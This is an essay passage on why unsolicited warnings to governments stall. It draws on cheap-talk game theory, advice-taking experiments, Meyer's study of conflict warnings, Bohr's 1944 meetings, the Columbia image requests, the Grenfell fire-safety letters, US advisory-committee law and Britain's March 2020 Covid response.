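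The model fixes where the line between alarm and no alarm must fall. Call it *t*. On hearing no alarm, the official knows only that the risk is somewhere between 0 and *t*, and responds at the midpoint, *t*/2. On hearing an alarm, the official responds at the midpoint of the rest, (1 + *t*)/2. An expert who sees a risk of exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise the line would shift. That expert's preferred response, *t* + *b*, therefore has to lie halfway between the official's two responses:

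*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + ¼

so *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the expert raises an alarm when the risk is above 0.3. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the official's response as 0.15 without an alarm and 0.65 with one. From an alarm, the official can infer only that the risk is above 0.3. The official therefore overreacts if the risk is 0.35 and does too little if it is 0.95. An expert who saw 0.95 can't correct this with words, because an expert who saw 0.35 would use the same ones.

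When *b* reaches 0.25, *t* falls to zero. The expert then raises the alarm at every level of risk, so the official learns nothing from it and, in the model, does best to discount it completely.

A smaller bias allows more gradations. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model to test the honesty of chatbots, calculates that the scale can have up to seven steps when the bias is 0.01, four when it is 0.04 and three when it is 0.08. Each step is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.04, the dividing lines fall at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, so the official can tell a tiny risk from a small one but can't distinguish 0.55 from 0.95. Experts known to lean towards alarm therefore have the most trouble conveying the most important difference, between a serious danger and a catastrophic one.

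Even a crude alarm helps the official. With no message, the official's best response is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.083. With a simple alarm from an expert whose bias is 0.1, Blume and colleagues put the average loss at 0.031, a reduction of nearly two thirds. The expert also gains, because vagueness hurts both of them.

Dean points out that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" outcome, in which the expert's messages are unrelated to the facts and the official ignores them. Neither can improve matters alone, because the official has no reason to listen to uninformative messages and the expert has no reason to take care over messages that will be ignored. A government office that has stopped reading letters from campaigners may be stuck in something like this, even if some of the letters are now good.

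Blume and colleagues review several extensions of the model that bear on the official's problem. In one, by Morgan and Stocken, the official is unsure whether the expert is unbiased or an alarmist. An unbiased expert can then report low risks precisely, but not high ones, because an alarmist would not have reported a low risk. This is a reason for AI safety researchers to say publicly when they think a feared capability has turned out to be harmless. In another, by Krishna and Morgan, the expert and the official talk back and forth before the expert's final report, which almost always makes it possible to convey more than a single message would. This works because chance affects how the exchange goes, which makes the expert more willing to be candid early on. The result shows that a conversation can work better than a letter containing the same claims, though it would be a stretch to say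 that it proves the value of meeting face to face.

People are probably less calculating than the model implies. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that in laboratory versions of the game, people reveal less as their interests diverge from the recipient's, but often still reveal more than the theory predicts. They are sometimes honest even when lying would benefit them. An official who treated every expert as purely strategic would therefore discard good information, as presumably would one who assumed that every campaigner was seeking funding.

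### How people treat advice they did not ask for

The models describe what a careful official would do. Psychologists have tested how people actually respond to advice, though most of their subjects weren't officials.

*Advise with Permission?* (Van Swol, MacGeorge and Prahl, 2017) experimentally compared three kinds of advice: permitted, where the adviser offered it and the recipient accepted; volunteered, where the adviser gave it without asking; and imposed, where the adviser asked, was refused, and gave it anyway. In the first study, people rated imposed advice lowest for quality and were least inclined to follow it. Volunteered advice did about as well as permitted advice, except on a highly personal task, where people were more inclined to follow permitted advice. In the second study, whose participants were not students, the gap between the two was larger, and people rated permitted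 advice more positively.

An unmandated warning is closest to volunteered advice, so these results suggest a modest penalty for the warner. A minister may impose a larger penalty than the participants did, because a warning about the minister's own policy is fairly personal. An expert who keeps pressing after an official has said no is in a worse position. Asking "May I send you two pages on this?" takes almost no effort, and if the official agrees, the expert has permission to give the warning.

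Wanting advice also matters separately from asking for it. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* reports a survey of people who had recently received advice and a study using hypothetical scenarios. People who had not asked for advice thought it less useful and were less likely to carry it out, but advice had better outcomes when the recipient wanted it, whether or not they had said so. An official who is privately worried about AI may therefore be much more receptive to a warning than the lack of a request suggests.

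Suspicion of the adviser's motives seems to be part of the explanation. According to an article on unsolicited advice at work by SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, people tend to see such advice as self-serving and so don't use it. Meyer describes a similar suspicion among decision-makers. According to a newspaper investigation he cites, American officials discounted some early coronavirus warnings because they saw a political bias about China in them. In the cheap-talk model, such suspicion is reasonable if the bias is real and large. But officials make a mistake when they infer bias just because nobody asked for the warning, since an expert who notices a danger before the government does cannot wait for a request.

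In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, Gino (2008) reported three experiments in which people used advice more when they had paid for it than when it was free, regardless of its quality. She linked this to the sunk-cost fallacy, the reluctance to waste money already spent. If the effect is real and carries over to governments, a minister would give a commissioned review more weight than an equally good free warning from an outside expert, merely because the department had paid for the review.

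There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The paper's page on Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, a site where researchers can account for the origins of their data, contains no statement from Gino, and a larger experiment suggests something rather different. In that experiment, reported in Ronayne and Sgroi's *Ignoring Good Advice* (2018), 1,503 people completed tasks and then chose whether to submit their own score or that of a higher-scoring adviser. About a quarter of the time they submitted their own and lost money as a result. They were less likely to use advisers who were relatively highly paid, and they ignored good advice more often when the adviser had won by skill rather than luck. Ronayne and Sgroi attribute this partly to envy. The finding about skill is awkward for experts, who usually cite their skill as the reason to listen to them. The two results can both be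 true, because being well paid isn't the same as being paid by the person receiving the advice. But together they give no clear reason to think that charging a fee would make an expert more persuasive.

People also discount advice simply because it isn't their own opinion. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger asked students to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. The students moved towards the advice, but gave their own first guess more weight than it deserved. Yaniv and Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting and suggested that it happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. They also found that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one, so a single false alarm could badly damage a warner's credibility.

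The effect could determine whether an official acts in a case like the one above. Suppose an official thinks a danger 2% likely and an equally well-informed expert says 20%. An official who weights the two estimates equally arrives at 11% and acts, but one who gives 70% of the weight (an illustrative figure) to their own estimate arrives at 7.4% and doesn't. If Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is right, the remedy is to show officials the reasons for an estimate as well as the number.

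Power seems to make the problem worse. In *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), See and three colleagues first surveyed working professionals and asked their co-workers how readily they took advice. Professionals who reported more power took less advice, according to their co-workers. In later studies, participants made estimates with the help of advice, and in two of these the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others. The powerful participants again used advice less, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement, and in the last study their final answers were less accurate. Ministers have more power than anyone in the sample, but they also have staff whose job is to tell them when they are wrong, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

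### How policymakers update

Vivalt and Coville ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). They asked participants how well they expected a development programme to work, showed them evidence from evaluations, and asked again.

The participants changed their minds, but they made two consistent errors. They changed their views more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. They also paid too little attention to the uncertainty around a result, so imprecise estimates influenced them too much relative to precise ones.

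If the first error carries over to warnings, officials will underreact to them, since a warning is bad news almost by definition. Whether it carries over is uncertain, because the bad news in these experiments was that a programme helped people less than hoped, with no catastrophe for anyone to be blamed for. Because of the second error, an expert who says "somewhere between 1% and 40%" may influence an official about as much as one who has strong evidence for a figure in the middle, so careful work on narrowing the range has less effect than it should. An expert who hides the uncertainty may also gain little, and could lose their reputation if the official finds out.

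These participants had come to a workshop about evidence and were shown the results they considered. The experiments therefore help explain how officials weigh evidence once they accept it as evidence, but they are less informative about whether an official would accept a stranger's warning. Studies of real warnings are more useful for that question.

### What happened to warnings about wars

The most thorough study of real warnings, *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), examines what became of warnings about armed conflict in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It covers three governments (the United States, Britain and Germany) and three international organisations (the United Nations, the European Union and the OSCE, a European security body). It compares "inside-up" warnings from diplomats and intelligence analysts with "outside-in" warnings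 from journalists and campaign groups.

*Outside-In Warnings* (2019), the chapter on campaign groups, draws on interviews with 154 people who worked for such groups and for think tanks, and with 127 foreign affairs journalists and officials. It also draws on a survey of analysts and officials who receive warnings, and on an analysis of what Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the International Crisis Group had published about six conflicts. These three groups are unusually large and well connected (the chapter calls them "advocacy superpowers"), so a small research group warning about AI should probably expect a harder time than they had.

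Meyer and his colleagues argue that much of the failure to prevent conflicts came from warnings that did not persuade leaders. Many others who write about conflict prevention think that leaders had good warnings but lacked the political will to act. On Rwanda, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* concludes that persuasive communication was no less of a problem than the will and ability to respond. If that is right, officials who did nothing had often not been convinced, and criticising their courage would not have helped.

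Meyer and colleagues single out six factors that best explain whether a warning persuaded anyone:

- how hard the particular conflict was to diagnose
- how much the recipient had at stake politically in the country
- the ability and credibility of the people warning from inside
- how far a small group of capable, credible outsiders got involved
- how many other issues were competing for attention
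- what policy the recipient was already committed to

A warner can influence only a few of these factors. Existing policy, political stakes and a crowded agenda depend on the recipient, and neither side controls how difficult the diagnosis is. The list also shows that the study doesn't rule out political will as an explanation. An official who dismisses a warning because it conflicts with existing policy is unreceptive in just the way the older accounts describe, even if the official sincerely finds the warning unconvincing.

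The choice of recipients is another reason for caution. *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (2019) calls the selection a "best-case design" because all six had clearly committed to preventing conflict. Lack of will is therefore less likely to be the problem among them, and it could matter far more in a government that has promised industry not to regulate AI. Asking officials afterwards is also a problem, since "the warning wasn't clear" is a more comfortable answer than "we didn't want to know". Meyer himself concedes that the key explanation may lie with decision-makers who can't deal with uncomfortable advice. The study makes a good case that persuasion often failed, but a weaker one for how often better persuasion would have changed the outcome.

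Meyer's findings about who persuades officials are easier to accept. According to Meyer, the most effective warners tended to have earned some personal trust from earlier contact, have a good record of analysis, understand what the decision-maker cared about, share the decision-maker's broad political outlook and take professional risks. Each trait fits the models fairly well. A record helps an official estimate how often the person raises false alarms. A shared outlook implies a small bias, so the official needs to discount the warning less. But an official who believes only like-minded people will hear several warnings from one school of thought and none from anywhere else.

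One of the most successful warnings in the research described the suffering in an escalating conflict and emphasised how the escalation would affect evangelical Christians, an important constituency at home, and the government's electoral chances. Heavy hedging obscured many other warnings, so experts have to be definite enough to be noticed without claiming more than they know. Meyer wants them to commit to estimates of likelihood, timing and scale. Meyer and Otto add that organisations that can't offer credible advice on what to do should stick to high-quality reporting, because weak recommendations damage their credibility.

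*What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) uses Darfur as its main example of successful warning, though success there came slowly. The study follows Andrew Natsios, the head of the American aid agency USAID, and Mukesh Kapila, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Sudan, who both warned about the violence. Both had the ability and credibility that the study treats as necessary, yet their influence varied over time and between organisations. Success depended on trying repeatedly, finding other channels and accepting some risk to their careers, and it helped that some recipients were already receptive.

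Mukesh Kapila was the UN's most senior humanitarian official in Sudan and had a duty to report on the country. In *Mukesh Kapila*, a 2007 Frontline interview, he says he privately alerted the Sudanese government, UN leaders and foreign ministries around the world, with little effect. He went public on BBC radio in 2004, which he says ended his career in the UN mainstream. Going public was a sign that he was sure of his facts, because someone unsure of them would have been foolish to take that risk. Since even an official in his position needed a radio broadcast to get through, one good meeting is unlikely to be enough for an outside expert.

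### Bohr's two meetings in 1944

Bohr advised the British side of the atomic bomb project on physics, but nobody had asked him about diplomacy, so his warning of an arms race was unmandated. He had better access than almost any outside expert, and within about three months he gave the warning in person to both Churchill and Roosevelt.

Bohr also had allies, but one of them had failed to persuade Churchill shortly before Bohr tried. In March 1944 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project and a colleague Churchill trusted, suggested that Britain consider telling the Soviet Union about the bomb, and Churchill flatly refused. The official historian Margaret Gowing describes this in *Britain and Atomic Energy 1939–1945* (1964).

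Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May, together with the prime minister's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Churchill and Cherwell spent much of the short meeting arguing with each other, and Bohr, who was famously hard to follow, barely made his case. "We did not speak the same language," he said afterwards. Bohr had about as much standing as a physicist can have, but that was mainly a reason to believe one part of his warning, that other countries could build the bomb too. His other main claim was that telling Stalin early would make an agreement more likely. Churchill considered himself a very good judge of Stalin and had no particular reason to think a physicist was a good one.

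Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August lasted more than an hour and went far better. He came away believing that the president favoured an approach to the Soviet Union. Less than four weeks later, Roosevelt signed the Hyde Park memorandum that rejected it. Roosevelt may have changed his mind when he talked to Churchill, or he may never have agreed and was just being charming, as he was with many visitors. An official can also show warmth without meaning it, and Bohr had no way to check.

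Churchill had grown suspicious of Bohr after learning that he had discussed the project with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had helped him reach Roosevelt, and was in touch with a Russian physicist. Bohr had shown that correspondence to British security officials. Churchill nevertheless wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was very near the edge of "mortal crimes". Churchill treated both the contacts that had got Bohr a hearing and the openness Bohr was recommending as evidence against him.

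Bohr was right that secrecy would not last. Soviet spies were already inside the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. But Churchill had some reason to doubt that Stalin would have accepted international control. Cherwell and others vouched for Bohr's loyalty, and he stayed free, but the policy did not change.

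## Why a believed warning stalls when no official is responsible for it

Churchill rejected Bohr's advice because he disagreed with it, but other warnings fail even though the officials who hear them think the danger may well be real. Often none of those officials is responsible for dealing with the danger, so each can reasonably expect somebody else to do it, and nobody does.

### What a sponsor supplies

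Government has arrangements for handling work it has asked for, but an unmandated warning needs an official to sponsor it and make those arrangements. The sponsor opens a file so that the evidence and replies are kept when officials change jobs. The sponsor also sets a date for a decision, because officials tend to put work with a deadline ahead of work without one, and secures staff time to check the claim and money for a test or a second opinion. A minister, a committee or a later inquiry can also ask the sponsor why nothing happened.

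This accountability probably matters most, because it means an official can be blamed for doing nothing. An official who spends £50,000 investigating a danger outside their own field will have to justify the expense. If they do nothing and the danger turns out to be real, colleagues can fairly say it was never their job.

As a result, the rule *p* × *L* > *C* can favour action for the government as a whole and inaction for every department in it. Suppose a danger has a 10% probability and would cause a loss of £50 million, which a £2 million precaution would avert. The expected saving is £5 million, so the government should pay. But if the loss would fall equally on five departments, each expects to save only £1 million, and none will spend £2 million of its own budget, even if everyone in all five believes the warning. They could split the bill and pay £400,000 each, but someone has to bring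 them together to agree to this.

Responsibility for AI is especially hard to assign because one system can concern the departments for defence, business and health at the same time. Legislatures have a similar difficulty, and members of Congress have disputed the jurisdiction of an AI committee.

### Three requests for photographs of Columbia

On 17 January 2003, the day after the space shuttle Columbia launched, engineers reviewing film of the launch saw that a large piece of foam insulation had hit its left wing. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the American military to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA managers stopped the request. On 1 February, Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven crew members.

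The people asking for photographs worked for NASA or its contractors, and some were assigned to assess the damage. Managers could not dismiss them as strangers or campaigners, so the case comes closer than most to isolating the effect of the channel used for a warning. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three separate requests.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened next |
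|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, chair of the group reviewing the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale agreed to look into it and phoned a Defense Department representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin phoned a military support office, stressing that he was only gathering information |
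| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, head of the shuttle engineering office at Johnson Space Center | Shack told Rocha the next day that shuttle managers were not asking for outside images |

An official route existed, but none of the three requests started that way. The damage team should have gone first to the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support during the flight. The request would then have gone to the Mission Management Team, which made the main decisions, and then to the flight dynamics officer, who could formally ask the military.

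Rocha's team went through the engineering department largely because the mission's managers had taken so little part in its work. Under NASA's procedures, the team should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and shuttle managers in charge, but it never did. The Board describes it as in "a kind of organizational limbo", with no guidance except the date on which managers expected its results. The team had skilled staff, but no manager took responsibility for getting it what it needed.

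Rocha asked in an email, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He explained that without better pictures, the team's estimates of the damage might range from acceptable to horrible.

On the morning of 22 January the informal calls began to work. Hale's contact reached US Strategic Command, where staff started to identify equipment that could photograph the shuttle. Hale also tried to make the request official. He asked Phil Engelauf, a colleague in mission operations, to involve the flight dynamics officer, and Engelauf began to do so. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team and had not authorised any of this.

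*Decision-making during the flight* gives the Board's best reconstruction of what Ham did. She asked Austin who wanted the images. She then called three other managers to ask where the request had come from and whether there was a "requirement" for it, and put the same question to Engelauf. All of them answered that they had not asked for images, knew of no official request and could not identify a requirement. Ham did not ask the damage team. At 8:30 a.m. a NASA liaison officer cancelled the request, which had lasted less than 90 minutes.

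A United Space Alliance manager told Pam Madera, the damage team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". The team discussed this that afternoon and concluded that its need was important but that it could not cite anything mandatory. When investigators later asked what the phrase meant, most members shrugged. The team needed images to assess the damage, but it had to show that the damage was serious to get them.

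The engineers also misunderstood the refusal. They took it as a final answer to Rocha's request, when managers were partly responding to the calls Hale and Austin had made. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day a member of mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own department. Rocha declined because the same managers would have had to support the request. A flight director then checked whether the shuttle programme wanted outside images, learned that it did not, and told colleagues he considered the matter "a dead issue".

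Even people responsible for safety deferred to the mission's managers. NASA's most senior safety official heard on 22 January about a possible request for images and left the decision to the shuttle managers. A week later, two headquarters officials discussed an offer of military images and decided to accept it, but only at low priority, because the mission's managers had already concluded that the foam strike posed no danger to the flight. Nobody took any pictures. The official minutes of the meeting where managers reached that conclusion did not mention the foam.

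The Board found that managers took the request for a non-critical engineering wish rather than an operational need, partly because it came through the engineering department. That route also let Ham end the matter by establishing that nobody had made the right kind of request, without any discussion of the wing.

But the managers had other reasons to say no. They had seen foam hit shuttles many times and did not believe it could cause critical damage, and a tile specialist they trusted kept telling them that any damage would be a maintenance problem. According to notes obtained by the Board, Ham also thought NASA could do nothing about any damage that photographs revealed. The damage team itself reported on 24 January that its analysis, despite large uncertainties, did not show a threat to the flight. An official request might therefore also have failed, but someone would have had to refuse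 it on its merits.

### Letters about fire safety before Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread up the building's combustible cladding and killed 72 people. Members of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Fire Safety, an informal group of MPs and peers, had been writing to ministers about fire safety for years. Such groups have none of the powers of a select committee, and this one's warnings were unmandated.

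Many of the group's letters followed from an earlier fire, which killed six people in 2009 at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London. In 2013 the coroner recommended a review of Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety in buildings. The group pressed ministers to carry out the review without delay and to encourage sprinklers in tower blocks. Stephen Williams, then a junior minister, replied in 2014 that he had seen nothing to suggest the changes were urgent and that he would not disrupt his department's work to bring them forward. The group had received a written answer from a minister, which is more than most outside warners get, but the guidance did not change.

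The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) found that officials and some ministers were repeatedly defensive and dismissive when the group raised legitimate concerns about cladding. It also found that officials did not treat the coroner's recommendations as urgent or explain clearly to the Secretary of State what he needed to do about them. A minister who signs a reply to a letter usually relies on officials to judge whether its concerns are valid.

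One relatively junior official in the department had day-to-day responsibility for the building regulations and Approved Document B. According to the inquiry, he did not tell more senior officials about the serious risks he had learned of, and they did not supervise him properly. Outside warnings therefore reached someone too junior to make the subject a priority, while the officials senior enough to do so heard too little about it. By February 2016 the department knew that some people in the construction industry feared builders were routinely breaching the regulations by using dangerous panels on tall buildings.

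Even a better channel might not have been enough. In December 1999 a select committee, which does have official standing, told the government that it should not wait for a fatal fire before reducing the risk from some kinds of cladding. In a large-scale test in 2001, panels of the type later fitted to Grenfell Tower burned violently, and the department did not publish the results. The inquiry also found that, after the Lakanal House fire, ministers' enthusiasm for deregulation so dominated the department's thinking that it ignored or delayed even matters of life and death. Anyone who sponsored the parliamentary group's warning would have had to argue against government policy.

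The inquiry describes in more detail how responsibility disappeared in a related case involving unqualified fire risk assessors. Anyone could sell fire risk assessments to building owners. In 2009 Sir Ken Knight, the government's chief fire adviser, was preparing a report that might have recommended amending the law. Louise Upton, who led the department's fire safety policy team, thought it was too soon and suggested a broader review instead. Knight adopted her proposal almost entirely, so ministers never considered the amendment. Brandon Lewis, who became a minister in the department in 2012, told the inquiry that he would not have opposed it, though he said this with hindsight, when it was easier to say.

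The department decided that the industry should solve the problem itself. A new body, the Fire Risk Assessment Competency Council, first met in March 2010 to agree standards, but its members had opposing interests. A consultant working for the department advised keeping the note of the meeting short, because a longer one would give members more to argue over. In December 2010, after taking evidence from fire brigades, boroughs and insurers, a committee of the London Assembly called for mandatory minimum standards of competence. Two months later, Upton warned the fire minister that the industry might do nothing unless the department stayed involved.

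The department did little more than attend meetings and make itself available to talk. It never told the council that it would reconsider regulation if the council made no progress. The council published guidance in 2011 and 2013 that assessors were free to disregard. When an industry group then proposed a "passport" grading each assessor's competence, Upton called the idea "control freakery" in an email, and the group gave it up in October 2013, partly because the government opposed regulation. Many people had agreed for years that incompetent assessors were a danger, but the officials who could have changed the rules had left the problem to a council that could not compel anyone to act.

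### How American law treats groups of outside advisers

In the United States, an official who wants to get regular advice from several outside experts has to consider the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. According to The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda*, Congress passed the Act to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions, while giving agencies an open way to use outside expertise.

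The Act applies when the president or a federal agency, seeking advice, sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders. Such a group needs a charter, a fairly balanced membership and a federal officer who attends its meetings. It must announce its meetings in advance, generally hold them in public and let people inspect its records. The charter must name the official who will receive the advice and the agency that will support the group, estimate the costs and staff time, and set an end date. A chartered committee therefore starts with most of what a sponsor supplies, though the official can still ignore its advice.

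Most unmandated warnings fall outside the Act. It generally does not cover a group that forms on its own and writes to an agency unasked, because the agency neither set up the group nor controls it. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department consulted about possible judges. The Court feared that a broad reading would cover almost any group an official asked for advice. The Act also does not apply to groups that advise Congress, so Sanders could invite Hinton to the Capitol without a charter.

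The Act also does not cover advice from an individual expert, because it governs committees. Government regulations extend this exemption to meetings at which an official asks several people for their separate opinions, provided the official is not seeking a joint recommendation. The distinction makes some sense. A group that agrees on a recommendation in private can gain the influence of an official body without any of its obligations, but if ten people disagree in front of an official, the official still has to decide between them.

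An American official who finds five AI researchers convincing can safely see them one at a time. If the official asks the five to meet regularly, settle their differences and send one set of recommendations, a court may decide that they are a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. A cautious government lawyer may well advise against a second meeting. The official then loses the chance to have the experts correct each other's mistakes, though opinions given separately are more likely to be independent. It is hard to know how often the Act deters officials, because meetings they decide not to hold leave no record.

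The Energy Department recently lost a case under the Act. Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, which wrote a report downplaying the effects of climate change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Although this advice was commissioned and described a danger as smaller than most experts believed, an official who convened a group to warn of a danger would run the same legal risk.

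The Environmental Protection Agency received the group's report in May 2025. The agency allegedly used it to justify proposing to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August. The Energy Department argued at first that the scientists had only supplied information, which would have exempted them from the Act. It also dissolved the group and argued there was nothing left to decide, as *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* recounts.

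In September 2025, Judge William Young rejected the argument about information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). On 30 January 2026, he declared that the group had been subject to the Act. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he found that the government had made up for withholding information by disclosing the group's records. He also dismissed the claims against the EPA for lack of persuasive evidence. In *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*, the Environmental Defense Fund called on the EPA to withdraw its proposal.

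The department had to fight a lawsuit and release its records, but the EPA had already had the report for eight months when the court ruled. An official determined to use an informal group might accept those consequences. The Act may therefore do more to deter cautious officials, who might have used such a group's advice responsibly.

### What mayors and city departments did with evidence

If responsibility matters as much as these cases suggest, information should have more effect when it reaches someone who can act on it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports relevant experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after hearing them. They valued larger studies more, which suggests they gave some attention to quality.

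In another, the researchers invited mayors to an information session at the annual convention of Brazil's municipalities. The session presented evidence that reminder letters encourage people to pay their taxes, and the mayors left with a printed summary. Hjort and colleagues found that municipalities whose officials attended were 10 percentage points more likely to be using such letters later. Columbia Business School's *Making academic research accessible can lead significant policy* reports this as a 33% increase, measured 15 to 24 months after the session. Together, the figures imply a rise from about 30% to about 40%.

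This is a large effect for one session and a leaflet. The policy was simple and ready to use, it brings in money, and a mayor who liked it could sponsor it at once. But the experiment had no comparison group of officials who heard the same evidence but lacked the power to act, so it cannot show that the mayors' authority made the difference. Hjort and colleagues conclude instead that a lack of information may help explain why governments fail to adopt effective policies. If they are right, some warnings that seem to have stalled for lack of a sponsor may never have reached the right person. Even so, on these figures about 60% of the municipalities whose officials attended were still not using the letters up to two years later.

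Lack of information is a weaker explanation for inaction in the 30 American cities studied in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024). These cities had worked with a specialist unit to run 73 randomised trials of "nudges", small changes to the messages they send to residents, so the results were much closer to commissioned advice than to a stranger's warning. When DellaVigna and colleagues went back to the 67 city departments that had taken part, they found that the cities had adopted the tested message in 27% of cases, or about 20 of the 73.

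The strength of the evidence did little to predict which messages cities adopted. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that cities adopted 25% of even the messages that had appeared to make things worse. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent, which made adoption more likely, or had created a new one.

DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so they favour organisational inertia over cost as the explanation. A city that already sends a letter has a person, a date and a postage budget for it. That person can change a paragraph quickly, whereas a new letter needs somebody to take it on every year. This inertia looks very much like the lack of a sponsor, although the researchers did not measure who was responsible for each message. They also did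 not randomly assign messages to be old or new, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

The experts and practitioners the researchers surveyed had expected evidence to matter more than it did. Somebody whose warning has stalled may make the same mistake and spend another year strengthening a case that officials already accept. They may do better to look for a bill, inspection or annual review that an official is already handling and that could include the proposed precaution. Sobel tried this with his amendment to the cyber security bill, but a suitable bill does not help much when the minister in charge of it disagrees.

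### The case for filtering by mandate

An official who ignores everything outside their mandate may be protecting the public. People who approach officials uninvited usually want something, and those with the most money can do it most often. Industry meets British ministers about AI far more often than ControlAI does. If officials acted on whatever they heard in such meetings, companies would gain far more than safety researchers. A comment on the Brazilian study, *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), supports the use of research by local leaders but warns that motivated people could overload them with selective evidence.

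The Climate Working Group is an example of what a mandate is supposed to prevent. A minister chose advisers who disagreed with most of their field, and they worked in secret on a report for use in a major decision. Environmental groups went to court to enforce the rules on outside advice. Relaxing those rules so that AI researchers can advise officials more freely would probably help other groups too, including some who say the researchers' fears are exaggerated.

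NASA also had a generally sensible reason for its procedures. After the cancellation, a liaison officer thanked the military for responding so quickly and asked it to check future requests with the designated officer before spending anything. According to the Board, he wanted to keep unofficial requests from alarming people about "potential problems that have not been fully vetted". Three people had asked for the same images by different routes, two callers had described a request for action as a request for information, and the military could not easily tell whether NASA wanted the pictures. An agency that responded to every such call would waste effort and sometimes act on a mistake.

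These are good arguments for controlling who can commit money and make decisions, but weaker ones for controlling which dangers officials look into. A mandate reflects the dangers that government knew about when it wrote the mandate, so new dangers are the most likely to have no official responsible for them. The filter also does not reliably keep out interested parties. Upton told ministers that businesses were unlikely to welcome further regulation, but the inquiry found that she had no evidence for this. An assumption about what business wanted had therefore influenced policy without any need for lobbying.

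Officials could instead filter warnings by credibility. In the earlier example of an office that receives 200 warnings a year, spending two weeks of staff time on each would take about nine full-time staff. Investigating only the 46 that seem credible would take about two, plus the time spent sorting all 200. A large department could spare that many people, but an MP with three staff could not. Some governments go further and require particular officials to reply.

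Checking a warning can also take much less effort than that. Ham made several calls to find out whether anyone had a requirement for the photographs. If she had also called the engineers studying the wing, she would have learned why they wanted them.

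## How an informal warning gains official backing

An informal warning can gain official backing when someone who already advises the decision-maker argues for it, or when an official commissions a body to assess it. An adviser can persuade the decision-maker in a weekend, but the decision-maker then has to trust the adviser's judgement. Officials find a commissioned assessment harder to dismiss because they asked for it, though it can take years and they may use it as a reason to wait.

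### Downing Street in March 2020

In early March 2020 the British government planned to slow the spread of Covid-19 rather than stop it. People with symptoms would isolate, vulnerable people would avoid contact, and the virus would pass through much of the population in a lower, longer wave. Ministers relied on commissioned advice from SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 report (2025) found that ministers had not given the group clear objectives.

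Dominic Cummings, the chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, brought the data scientist Ben Warner into Downing Street after the December 2019 election. Nobody had asked Warner, a physicist by training, to review the epidemic plan, but he sat in on SAGE meetings and became worried that hospitals could not cope with the epidemic the scientists were forecasting. Cummings also consulted people outside government, including the mathematician Tim Gowers and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Because he had asked for their views, their advice was informal but not unmandated.

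On the evening of Friday 13 March, Cummings and Warner were sketching a "Plan B" when Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, came in. She had just learned from a colleague that the government had no workable plan, and she told them the country was heading for disaster. The next day they told Johnson that the existing policy would overwhelm the health service and that he would have to order a lockdown, which nobody had prepared.

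| March 2020 | In Downing Street | Official scientific advice |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 13 | Cummings and Warner start work on an alternative plan | SAGE finds that the UK has more cases than it thought, but warns that suppressing the virus completely would cause a second peak |
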